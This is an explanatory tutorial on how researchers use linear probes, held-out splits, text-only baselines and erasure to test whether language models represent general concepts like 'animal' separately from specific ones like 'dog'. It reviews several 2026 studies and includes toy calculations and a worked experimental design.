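# Probing whether language models represent general and specific concepts separately

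## Parent concepts, child concepts and what separate representation means

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict the next word. In the process, they also learn which things are kinds of other things. When asked whether a dog is an animal, a current model answers correctly. Research on concept hierarchies examines how the network produces such answers. The network turns each word into a long list of numbers. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on those numbers, or they alter the numbers and observe how the output changes. They use the results to try to work out how the network represents a general concept like "animal" in relation to specific ones like "dog".

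A language model that reads "dog" may represent "animal" separately from "dog", and use the same representation of "animal" when it reads "cat" or "horse". Or it may represent only specific concepts, thousands of them, with the animals close together because people write about them in similar ways. "Animal" would then be just a name for the region they occupy. Both models would correctly answer that a dog is an animal, and in both, a classifier could separate the animals it was trained on from vehicles. The difference matters when the classifier is tested on a new animal, or when someone tries to change one concept without changing the other.

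In a pair such as "animal" and "dog", the more general concept is the parent concept and the more specific one is the child concept. Linguists call the corresponding words a hypernym and a hyponym, and words that share a hypernym, such as "dog" and "cat", are co-hyponyms. The labels are relative, so "mammal" is a child of "animal" and a parent of "dog".

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of hundreds to thousands of numbers for each one. This starting vector, the embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using information from the surrounding text.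 By the end, the vectors for "bank" in the two sentences are very different.

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. One occurrence of "dog" has as many hidden states as the model has layers, and another occurrence in a different sentence has a different set. Researchers who describe "the" representation of a dog therefore have to specify which hidden states they mean.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, using the unembedding matrix, which holds one fixed vector per token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives the probability of token y after text x as proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y. Researchers can therefore look for "animal" in the hidden states that the model computes as it reads or in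 the fixed unembedding vectors. A finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

A linear probe is about the simplest tool for detecting a concept in a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight from w, adds up the results and adds a constant b, giving w·h + b. If the total is positive, the probe classifies the input as "animal", and otherwise as "not an animal". Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the model.

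### Is-a hierarchies and WordNet

The labels usually come from WordNet, a database of English that records is-a relations, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet's graph of hypernyms as its working definition of a semantic hierarchy, and most of the field does something similar. A word can have more than one parent, so the graph is not quite a tree, and Nava and Wyart had to pick one parent per word before they could measure distances in it. Some studies also use part-of hierarchies, such as Tokyo within Japan within Asia.

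"General" here differs from "abstract" in the everyday sense of intangible. *Word Ladders* (2024), which describes an app for collecting people's judgements about words, points out that "food" is more general than "banana", while "belief" is less tangible than "banana". People often assume that the two properties go together. Without a check, a probe that has learned to tell tangible from intangible things could be mistaken for a probe for generality. *Word Ladders* also warns that WordNet is richer than what speakers know, so a model that departs from it may be closer to ordinary usage.

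### The linear representation hypothesis in 2026

Linear probes rest on an older idea, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in word embeddings the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". The idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

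They also found that those papers define the hypothesis differently. In its strong form, it covers every feature a network uses, which is false because models place some features, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, on circles. In its weak form, it covers only some features, so it can't be refuted because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis separately for each combination of model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a great deal. When Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while a probe for "my" discs against "yours" reached 99%. Similarly, "animal" might look linear under one way of labelling the words and much less so under another.

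*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the hypothesis into the claim that hidden states are sums of feature directions and the claim that a linear probe can read each feature from those states. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses a weak version in which a hidden state is a sum of points drawn from many nearly orthogonal shapes, only some of which are straight rays.

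Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a probe's weights from a steering vector, which is added to a hidden state to steer the model. Both are lists of the same length, but they change differently when the hidden states are rescaled. If every value along one axis doubles, the steering vector's entry on that axis must also double, while the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. Such a rescaling can also change the angles between directions, so a claim that a parent concept's direction is orthogonal to a child's, as with "animal" and "dog", depends on how angles are measured. Anyone who makes such a claim should state which measure they chose and why.

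*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) is the reference point for hierarchies. Earlier theory dealt with contrasts, such as male and female. "Animal" has no natural opposite, so Park and colleagues extended the theory to features like "is an animal" and estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3 model families. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory applies only to the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix, whereas most probing results for other features are strongest at intermediate layers, a mismatch that nobody has yet explained.

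### Four accounts of what a parent concept is

If a linear probe detects "animal" in the hidden states for "dog", at least four different arrangements inside the model could have produced that result.

On the *average account*, the parent is just the average of its children's vectors. This idea has a precedent in *Instantiation* (2018), a study of word embeddings that compared named people with the nouns for what they are, such as Marie Curie with "scientist". Two people under the same noun were more similar on average (0.22) than a person and the noun (0.16), and the average of the people's vectors represented the category better than the noun's vector did. The vector for the word "animal" may therefore differ from the concept that dogs and cats have in common.

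*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applied the same idea to language models, using 962 concepts in 23 categories from THINGS, a collection of everyday object concepts. It left out one concept at a time, averaged the rest of each category, and assigned the omitted concept to the category with the nearest average. It also ran an alternative procedure that gives a concept the category of its nearest neighbour. This alternative can classify "horse" as an animal without a vector for "animal".

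In the *shared-part account*, the parent is a separate component that every child's vector contains, along with a part of the child's own. Nava and Wyart attribute this account to Park and colleagues and give the example of "bird", which keeps the component for "animal" and adds a refinement that distinguishes birds from other animals. Their own explanation for why models look this way is word statistics, a rival view. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) state one prediction of the shared-part account in their conference slides for the paper: the vector for "animal" should have the same inner product with the output vector of every animal word, such as "dog" or "tiger". The account also predicts that the child's own part is orthogonal to the parent's.

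Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a general version of the same idea. They write the representation of a text x as a sum z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …, where each a is a fixed direction for one feature and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. Only a few features are active in any text, meaning that their z's are nonzero. In a hierarchy, the parent feature is active whenever the child feature is.

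Pure addition may be too simple, though. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took words that belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and split each vector into a part for the word, a part for the class, and a remainder specific to the combination. In six pretrained models the remainder was always present, and it grew from layer to layer. It even appeared in small networks that learned an artificial language with no such combinations. There it was tiny, at a median of about 0.5% of the representation in the widest networks, but it was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with 5% expected by chance. This is only suggestive for parent and child concepts, because grammatical class is not an is-a relation. If the result carries over, the "animal" part of "dog" would differ a little from the "animal" part of "horse", and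 a single shared part would be an approximation.

A third possibility is that concepts are *nested regions*. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) argues that if concepts are vectors, it is unclear how one point could be more general than another. Regions avoid this problem because one can contain another. In Xiong's version, each attribute, such as "has fur" or "lays eggs", cuts the space in two with a flat boundary, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. "Dog" has every attribute of "animal" and some more, so its region lies inside the region for "animal".

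Xiong tested this on five WordNet domains by scoring how well one concept satisfies another's attributes and using the score to predict which concept falls under which. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, the region method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 77.1, compared with 66.7 for a baseline built on averages and 47.3 for random directions. Across all models and domains, the region method ranged from 57.1 to 77.1, well short of clean containment. The attribute labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, so the test partly measures agreement between models.

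The region account and the shared-part account differ in what they predict for atypical members. A sponge is an animal, but it has few of the attributes that people associate with animals. Under the shared-part account, every child contains a common part, so "sponge" should score as high on it as "dog" does. Under the region account, attributes form the boundaries of "animal", so "sponge" should lie near a boundary or outside the region.

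The last and most modest account is that a model may have *a single coordinate for generality*, along which "animal" and "plant" lie further out than "dog" and "tulip". Several studies of word embeddings used vector length as this coordinate, but they differed on whether general words have longer or shorter vectors. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) expected general words to lie closer to the origin, because they occur in more varied contexts. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) used a design that gives general words longer vectors. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) found that length separated hypernyms from hyponyms in embeddings trained on artificial text generated from WordNet, but not in those trained on text with ordinary thematic associations. Length also tends to track word frequency,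 so an apparent coordinate for generality may be one for frequency.

A coordinate for generality can coexist with any of the other accounts. In Nava and Wyart's theory of word embeddings, the strongest pattern of variation depends only on a word's depth in the tree, and weaker patterns split animals from plants. But a coordinate for generality could not represent "animal" by itself, because it would show only that "dog" is more specific than both "animal" and "plant", not that a dog is an animal.

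### A toy example with dog, cat and horse

A small calculation shows what kind of test can separate the first two accounts. Let p, e1, e2, e3 and e4 be orthonormal vectors, meaning that each has length 1 and the inner product of any two different ones is 0. On the shared-part account, with p as the animal part,

dog = p + e1, cat = p + e2, horse = p + e3.

On the average account there is no p, and

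dog = e1, cat = e2, horse = e3.

In both cases let car = e4. Suppose a researcher has only dogs and cats to train on. They average the two vectors to get an animal direction, then score each word by its inner product with that direction. On the shared-part account, the direction is p + (e1 + e2)/2. "Dog" scores 1.5, with 1 from the shared part and 0.5 from e1, while "horse" shares only p with the direction and scores 1. On the average account, the direction is (e1 + e2)/2, so "dog" scores 0.5 and "horse" scores 0.

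| | dog (seen) | cat (seen) | horse (unseen) | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-part account | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average account | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The probe separates the training words perfectly under both accounts, because "dog" and "cat" score above "car" and any threshold in between sorts them. The accounts differ only on "horse", which was not used in training and scores well above "car" if there is a shared part, but exactly the same as "car" if there is not. Researchers therefore use the unseen-child test, in which they train a parent probe on some children and test it on others they left out.

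Testing on unseen children is still necessary when there are more training children. With n training children, a seen child scores 1 + 1/n on the shared-part account and 1/n on the average account, while an unseen child still scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A probe fitted by an optimiser can do better on the seen children than a plain average, which makes the problem worse. If the children's vectors are linearly independent, as a few hundred words in a space of a few thousand dimensions can easily be, then for any labelling of them, even a random one, some linear probe will reproduce it.

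Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a version of this argument that includes noise. They consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. Its accuracy on blue shapes depends on α, which they call "abstraction" and define as the cosine of the angle between the square-minus-circle directions for red and blue shapes. The error on blue shapes is approximately Φ(−‖u‖α/2σ), where ‖u‖ is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, σ is the noise along the probe and Φ is the normal distribution function.

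The same formula applies to animals and vehicles. If vehicles have their own shared part q, so that car = q + e4 and bus = q + e5, the direction from "car" to "dog" and the direction from "bus" to "horse" have a cosine of 0.5. With σ = 0.25, a probe trained on the first pair then misclassifies about 2% of examples from the second. Without the shared parts, the cosine is 0 and the error is 50%, the same as guessing.

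Passing the unseen-child test can rule out a parent that exists only as a summary of the children in the training set, but it does not show that the model treats "animal" as one thing. The animals in the average account above have nothing in common, whereas real animals overlap in many ways. Suppose they overlap only in pairs, so that dog = r + s, cat = r + t and horse = s + t, with r, s and t orthonormal. No ingredient is present in all three, yet the average of "dog" and "cat" scores 1.5 on "dog", 1.5 on "cat" and 1 on "horse", just as it would if all three shared a part. The lengths and angles of the three vectors are also the same in both cases, so measuring these vectors alone cannot distinguish the two. Showing that the model treats "animal" as one thing requires evidence about what happens when somebody changes that representation.

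### Decodable, separate, used

Papers on this subject often slide between three claims, and the evidence for one can be quite weak evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the parent is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read "animal" from the hidden state for "dog". Lee and colleagues define this relative to a set of test examples, which is the most important part of the definition for hierarchies because a parent can be decodable over dogs and cats but not once horses are added. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

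A stronger claim is that the parent is *represented apart* from its children. The hidden state for "dog" would then have one part shared with other animals and another specific to dogs, so that one could in principle remove either and keep the other. In the toy example, removing p from "dog" leaves e1, which still distinguishes it from "cat" but doesn't mark it as an animal. Erasure attempts this on real hidden states by removing the directions that a probe relies on.

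A further claim is that the model *uses the parent as an abstraction*, meaning that its output depends on the parent part in the same way for different children. Even an accurate probe cannot establish this. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both decoding and use. They found directions for parent concepts, checked how often these identified the right parent, and then edited hidden states along them to see whether the model would come to favour a different parent. For organisms in Llama 3.2 3B, the directions were right 90% of the time and the edits worked 65% of the time. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the directions were nearly as accurate, at 80%, but the edits worked only 12% of the time. The 12% applies only to these directions, and the model may still use the parent through another direction that the method did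 not find.

Use can also show up in behaviour. People who are told that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested for this in models whose training data they could control. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree so that closer relatives shared more properties. They then mixed sentences about the entities into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open research models. One additional property appeared with only one entity, never with its sibling. For the sibling, the trained models gave this property a higher probability than the properties of more distant entities. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training data. In OLMo 2 1B, clustering the hidden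 states of the eight names recovered the whole tree.

No sentence in that training data named a category, so the models cannot have learned the grouping from a word like "animal". Still, the result fits more than one of the accounts. A common part for each category would produce it, but so would eight vectors that merely lie closer together the more properties their concepts share, if learning a new fact about one concept also affected those nearby.

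## Choosing the concepts and splitting the data

Before training a probe, researchers choose which concepts to test, how to present them to the model and which examples to hold back. These choices heavily affect what the probe's score can mean. One probe of BERT, an early Google language model that fills in blanked-out words, fell from 93% accuracy to 58% when the only change was which words appeared in its training data.

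### Hierarchies, names and parents

WordNet covers ordinary nouns at many levels and links the senses of words, not their spellings. Places have more certain labels, since nobody disputes that Tokyo is in Japan, and there are tens of thousands of them. But Tokyo is part of Japan, while a dog is a kind of animal, so a finding about places may not hold for dogs and animals. With occupations, the children are usually named people. Placing Babe Ruth among baseball players requires a fact about him, whereas placing dogs among animals requires only the meaning of the word "dog". For organisms, biologists have already built a deep tree, though everyday usage sometimes conflicts with it. Sakata and colleagues, whose five domains include places, occupations and organisms, decoded the parents of "dolphin" from Llama 3.1 8B and got "cetacean", which is correct, and then "fish", which is wrong.

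Single-token names are the simplest to handle because each has one hidden state per layer and one unembedding vector. Park and colleagues' method for unembedding vectors works only on such names. Using only single-token names rules out most people and places, and it favours common words, because tokenizers tend to split rare ones. For longer names, researchers must choose which token's hidden state to use or how to combine several. Sakata and colleagues use the state at the last token, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) averages the states of a word's pieces. It leaves out multiword terms and proper names, because these bring in encyclopaedic knowledge and the problem of how parts of a phrase combine.

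Long names can also contain the answer. The last word of "The New York Times Company" is enough to identify it as a company, even without a concept of companies. Spelling can mislead as well. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) examined 50 of BERT's wrong answers to prompts such as "A robin is a ___" and found that 12% were fragments of the noun in the prompt, as in "A penknife is a pen."

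Sakata and colleagues use a hierarchy with one parent per child so that every example has a single right answer. When a child has several parents, a reasonable answer can be marked wrong. Of the same 50 BERT answers, 14% named a valid parent that was not on the list of nine categories. Distances also become ambiguous, so Cao and colleagues dropped the pairs joined by routes of different lengths, about 5% of the total, from their test of indirect relations. Negative examples need the most care, because a word's second parent can easily be labelled as a wrong answer.

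### Prompt, token position and facts the model knows

A researcher can take hidden states from ordinary sentences or from a prompt that the parent would complete, such as "Tokyo is part of". Ordinary sentences show what the model represents when it isn't being prompted for a category, but their other words may reveal the category, as "barked" does for "dog". A prompt keeps the context constant, but if worked examples come before it, the model may already be computing the parent when it processes "Tokyo". Sakata and colleagues put five examples before each question, so their results describe a model that has already been shown the task.

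The wording of the prompt also affects the results. On 576 prompts, Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT picked the right category out of nine for 67.5% of words in the singular ("A robin is a ___") and 44.1% in the plural ("Robins are ___"). It was right in both forms for 36.6%, so testing only the singular would have made BERT's knowledge look almost twice as reliable as it was.

Token position can change what a probe measures. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ideas such as ambition in short texts, using either the state at the last token or the average over all tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the average did better at most layers. But averaging the input embeddings, before the model had done any processing, gave 87% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the last token's input embedding. Much of the averaged probe's success therefore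 came from which words were in the text. For a concept hierarchy, the last token of the child concept's name is usually the better choice, because it limits how much information the probe can use from the rest of the sentence.

Another choice is whether to keep only facts that the model answers correctly. Filtering makes a failure easier to interpret: if the model correctly answers that a robin is a bird but the probe can't find "bird", then the probe missed it or the model stores it in another form. But filtering also makes the sample less representative. Sakata and colleagues' filter kept 74–90% of the lowest-level places, depending on the model, but only 29–44% of the lowest-level research topics. A high score after filtering applies only to the facts that the model answers correctly. Filtering also produces a different dataset for each model, so for their main comparison they used only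 examples that passed the filter for all four models.

### Lexical memorisation

Some probes take one hidden state and predict whether its word names an animal. Others take two vectors, one for a possible child concept and one for a possible parent, and predict whether the child is a kind of the parent. The second sort can succeed without comparing the two words. If "animal" appears in many correct pairs during training, the probe may learn to accept any pair that contains "animal". Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) named this lexical memorisation in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*

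They demonstrated it on five sets of word pairs, using word embeddings that predate large language models. On the largest set, a classifier given only the identity of y reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 under a random split. Adding information about the words' contexts did not improve the score. They then divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test, which meant discarding about half of each dataset. Even then, in four of the five sets, a classifier given only y scored within five points of the best classifier given both words.

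Because the training and test sets had no words in common, the classifiers could not have been recalling parents seen in training. Levy and colleagues argue that the classifiers had learned to recognise a "prototypical hypernym", a word that behaves like a category name, for instance by often following "other" or "any". To check, they built mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal) by combining children and parents from different correct pairs. The classifiers accepted these almost as readily as the real ones. According to the fitted line, a classifier that recognised 80% of true pairs would also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones.

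For a linear probe this is partly a matter of algebra. If the probe reads x and y side by side, its score is s(x, y) = u·x + v·y + b, with one term for each word and none for the combination. It follows that

s(dog, animal) + s(banana, fruit) = s(dog, fruit) + s(banana, animal).

If the probe gives both true pairs a positive score, the right-hand side is positive too, so the probe must accept at least one of the false pairs. Cao and colleagues avoid this by scoring a pair as xᵀWy, where the matrix W holds a weight for each product of a number in x and a number in y.

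Ravichander and colleagues brought the problem to language models. Their probe received BERT's vectors for both words, along with their difference and their element-by-element product, and passed them through a small hidden layer. The child words in the test were always new. When the parent words had appeared in training, accuracy was 92.8%. When both words were new, it fell to 58.5%, with 50% expected from guessing. (Cao and colleagues summarise the study the other way round, with the child as the familiar word.)

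One of the paper's controls suggests that lexical memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop. A probe given only the parent scored 48.4% even when the parents were familiar, because each wrong pair used a category from the same broad group as the right one. The probe given both words scored 92.8%, so it must have used the child's vector as well. It may have learned roughly where the children of each familiar parent lie, which would help with a new bird but not with a parent absent from its training data. If so, BERT passed a version of the unseen-child test but failed a harder test of whether one is-a rule works for any pair of words.

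The harder test is still difficult with a newer model than BERT. In 2026, Cao and colleagues trained a probe to classify word pairs as having one of six relations or as unrelated, with no word appearing in both the training and test sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's F1 score on hypernyms was only 0.25 higher than that of a probe trained on random vectors. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ.

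### Random splits, splits by word and splits by subtree

The three common ways of dividing the data hold back progressively more.

| Split | Held out of training | What a high score can show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Some examples, but not their words | The probe can read the label for familiar words | Memory of individual words |
| By word | Every occurrence of the test words | The parent is decodable for new children | Close neighbours in training, such as "donkey" for "horse" |
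| By subtree | A whole branch, such as all birds | The parent is decodable across branches | Another property that all the positives share, such as being alive |

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, compared several splits on the same models. They wrote questions about 506 electoral wards in England, such as whether one ward is west of another. They then used a probe to classify each question as being about direction, distance, topology (whether one place contains or borders another) or some combination of these. In a hierarchy of these concepts, direction is the parent of north, south, east and west.

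With a random split, probes on five Llama and Qwen models scored at least 99.95%. In the paper's "single-token split", the probe was trained on north and south and tested on east and west, with similar divisions for distance and topology. ("Token" here means a concept word, regardless of how many tokens its name takes up.) Accuracy fell to 80–83%, still well above the 14% expected from guessing evenly among the seven classes. The probes therefore did generalize to unseen child concepts, but the random split overstated their accuracy on these concepts by nearly 20 points.

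Three Mistral models scored 52.8–58.0% on the random split and 22.5–29.4% on the single-token split. Radouane and colleagues conclude that these models have a limited capacity for abstraction, but the random-split scores make that doubtful. The class of each question depends on which concept words it contains, so a program that searched for words like "west" or "near" would get almost everything right. A probe that scored only about 55% missed information that was plainly in the input. A problem with how the probe was fitted, or with the scale of the hidden states, could explain that as easily as a lack of abstraction could. The further drop on the single-token split is therefore weak evidence about whether Mistral models represent direction as a parent concept.

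Radouane and colleagues also held out combinations of familiar words, such as "far" together with "east". Probes on the five Llama and Qwen models still scored above 99%, because every individual word had appeared in the training data. Holding out combinations can therefore still let a probe succeed by recognizing individual words.

When splitting the data by word, Cao and colleagues grouped words by dictionary form, so that "leg" and "legs" always fell on the same side of the split. They also removed pairs that occurred in the same sentence, because the model's representation of each word may contain information about the other.

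For places, Sakata and colleagues trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. This split tests whether a rule for getting from child to parent works on parents that were not in the training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it has no label for "Asia", so they had to train it on part of the test data to include it as a baseline. For a probe that detects a single parent, the equivalent is to hold out one branch below that parent, for example by training on mammals and fish and testing on birds.

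### Text-only baselines

Holding out words doesn't remove every clue in the text. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples and labels as the probe, but without the model's hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score gives no evidence about the model.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside the study of hierarchies. It probes whether a model's hidden states show what a user's request calls for: outside information, some calculation, or an action that changes something, such as a booking. These three yes-or-no questions make eight classes, and a prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right. On 920 test requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.02%. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and adjacent word pairs in a request, scored 83.26%. Adding short strings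 of letters raised this to 85.98%, and a separate sentence-embedding model reached 84.13%.

So a classifier could reach most of the probe's 94% accuracy from the wording alone. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request already includes the number it asks for. On these requests, the probe scored 60.45% and the bag-of-words classifier 38.64%. The probe's lead grew from 11 points to 22, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain information the baselines lack. But the probe also lost about a third of its accuracy, so it had relied partly on the wording.

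One of their other probes is relevant to the geographical results. It scored 92.50% on the main test with Mistral 7B v0.3, one of the three models that did so badly on the geographical data, and scored the same with Qwen 3 8B.

For the concept "animal", useful baselines include a classifier that sees only the letters of each name and one trained on the model's input embeddings. Phrases such as "hot dog" and "rocking horse" can serve as misleading cases because they contain animal names but don't refer to animals.

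### Frequency, basic-level names and ambiguous words

A probe may also pick up how common a word is. Ravichander and colleagues found that the words whose category BERT got right in the singular and plural prompts occurred about 5,100 times on average in Wikipedia, compared with about 4,400 for the words it got wrong. The difference is modest but statistically significant. If the animals in a dataset are mostly common words and the other items are mostly rare, a probe can separate them by frequency alone.

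A more general word is not always a more common one. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people prefer to name things at a middle level of generality, now called the basic level. Most people who see a poodle call it a dog, not a mammal or a poodle. "Dog" is a more common word than both its child, "poodle", and its parent, "mammal". If a dataset only has pairs like "poodle" and "dog", where the parent is more common, a probe for generality can succeed by detecting familiar words. Including pairs like "dog" and "mammal" as well means that frequency no longer reliably indicates which word is more general.

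Ambiguous words cause a different problem, because a label like "animal" applies to only one sense of "bat". *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports an experiment that took the hidden state of an ambiguous word from one context, inserted it into another, and measured how far the model's predictions changed to match the original context. For unrelated senses in Llama, the overlap in predicted tokens was about 0.3 when early layers were swapped, 0.75 for middle layers and 0.95 for late ones. The late figure is unsurprising because little processing remains after those layers, but the low early figure suggests that an early-layer state does not yet determine which sense the model will use. A probe trained on early layers to recognize "bat" as an animal may therefore be learning from a state that also serves for the baseball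 sense.

Ravichander and colleagues avoided ambiguous words by using only words with a single sense in WordNet. That makes the labels reliable but leaves out most everyday words. Cao and colleagues used text in which people had marked the sense of each word, which keeps the ambiguous words but limits the choice of sentences.

### Near-miss negatives

The negative examples determine which concept a probe learns. If the positives are animals and the negatives are vehicles, a probe that detects living things instead of animals will still score perfectly. Adding plants to the negatives would lower its score. Randomly chosen negatives tend to be too easy. In Cao and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.46 above the random-vector control on unrelated pairs, nearly twice its margin on hypernyms.

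Near-miss negatives are examples that resemble the positives in as many ways as possible but lack the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues produced them through a procedure they call delineating a concept. They first wrote a definition. They then took short passages from old novels as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts on the pattern of each, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, the speaker in one text aims to reach a million followers, while the speaker in the other needs the followers to see something. They relabelled every text with a second prompt, which they refined until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. They kept only pairs whose two texts had received opposite labels, so that every sentence pattern occurred equally often among the positives and the negatives.

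This controls sentence structure much better than vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues got their 87% from averaged input embeddings on this same matched data, presumably because words like "aim" and "reach" are common in texts about ambition. They also acknowledge that one model generated both the training and the test texts, so a probe could learn that model's style.

Single nouns are easier to match because the sentence around them can stay the same. The near misses for "animal" are then other living things, and those for "bird" are other animals.

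### A small worked design

Suppose the question is whether a model represents "animal" separately from "fish". "Fish" is a better child concept than "trout" because it has members of its own that a researcher can hold out for testing. A probe for "trout" would mostly detect the word "trout".

| | Positives for "animal" | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 mammals and 30 fish (dog, cow, trout) | 30 trees and 30 vehicles (oak, van) |
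| Held-out words | 10 more mammals and 10 more fish (horse, salmon) | 10 more trees and 10 more vehicles (birch, truck) |
| Held-out branches | 20 birds (robin, owl) | 20 vegetables (carrot, leek) |

The probe for "fish" uses the same words with different labels. The 30 training fish are its positives, and the mammals are its near-miss negatives.

Every word goes into the same 20 sentence openings, such as "All morning we had been talking about the", which suit a van as well as a cow. In left-to-right models like Llama, words after the name can't affect its hidden state. The researcher records the state at the name's last token. Because the openings don't indicate which sense of a word is meant, the researcher has to exclude ambiguous names like "crane" and "seal". The positives and negatives should be similar in frequency and number of tokens. The researcher also asks the model directly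 whether each thing is an animal, and reports the probe's accuracy both for all words and for those the model got right.

Accuracy on the training words is weak evidence, since a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of so few words. If the probe does well on "horse" and "salmon" but poorly on birds, it has probably learned mammals and fish as two separate groups. If it labels birds as animals but also labels carrots as animals, it may have learned something closer to "food", which would also separate trout and cows from oaks and vans. There is good evidence that "animal" is decodable across branches only if the probe labels the birds as animals and the vegetables as non-animals, and does both clearly better than the letter and input-embedding baselines.

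Combining 120 training words with 20 openings gives 2,400 hidden states but adds no new concepts. Margins of error should therefore come from resampling words rather than sentences, much as Choo and colleagues resampled whole groups of related requests. With 20 birds in the test, each bird counts for five percentage points, no matter how many sentences it appears in.

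## Training parent and child probes and removing one to test the other

After choosing and dividing the words, a researcher can train the probes, erase the information they detect, and train them again. These methods come mostly from studies of grammar, gender and truthfulness, but they can be applied to "animal" and "dog" with a few changes.

### The procedure

1. Run every sentence through the model and save the hidden state at the last token of each name, at every layer.
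2. At each layer, fit one probe for the parent (animals against non-animals) and one for each child (dogs against other animals).
3. Score the parent probe on the children left out of training.
4. Compare the directions of the parent and child probes.
5. Erase the parent from the hidden states and train new child probes on what remains. Then go back to the original states, erase a child and train a new parent probe.
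6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions, to find out how much damage any erasure of that size does.

The probes in step 2 are usually logistic regressions. Each example i has a hidden state hᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 for animals and −1 for everything else. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖².

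The first term, the logistic loss, is close to zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as an example moves further onto the wrong side. The second term, the regularisation penalty, keeps the weights small. Without it, the loss would have no minimum whenever a boundary separates the training examples perfectly, because making w longer would always lower the loss. Such a boundary nearly always exists for a few hundred words. Researchers choose λ using words outside both the training and test sets.

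The toy example from the first section shows why the child probes need siblings as negatives. In that example, dog = p + e1, cat = p + e2, horse = p + e3 and car = e4, where p is the shared animal part. The difference between "dog" and "cat" is e1 − e2, which contains no p. The difference between "dog" and the average of "cat" and "car" is p/2 + e1 − e2/2 − e4/2, so erasing that direction to remove "dog" would also remove some of "animal".

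For step 4, the ordinary cosine between two probes can mislead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tried to predict from the angles how well each probe would work on the other kinds. Their hidden states had 8,192 numbers but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so much of each probe's weight vector concerned directions that hardly matter. They therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

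cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The simplest erasure in step 5 is a projection, which subtracts from each hidden state its component along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w.

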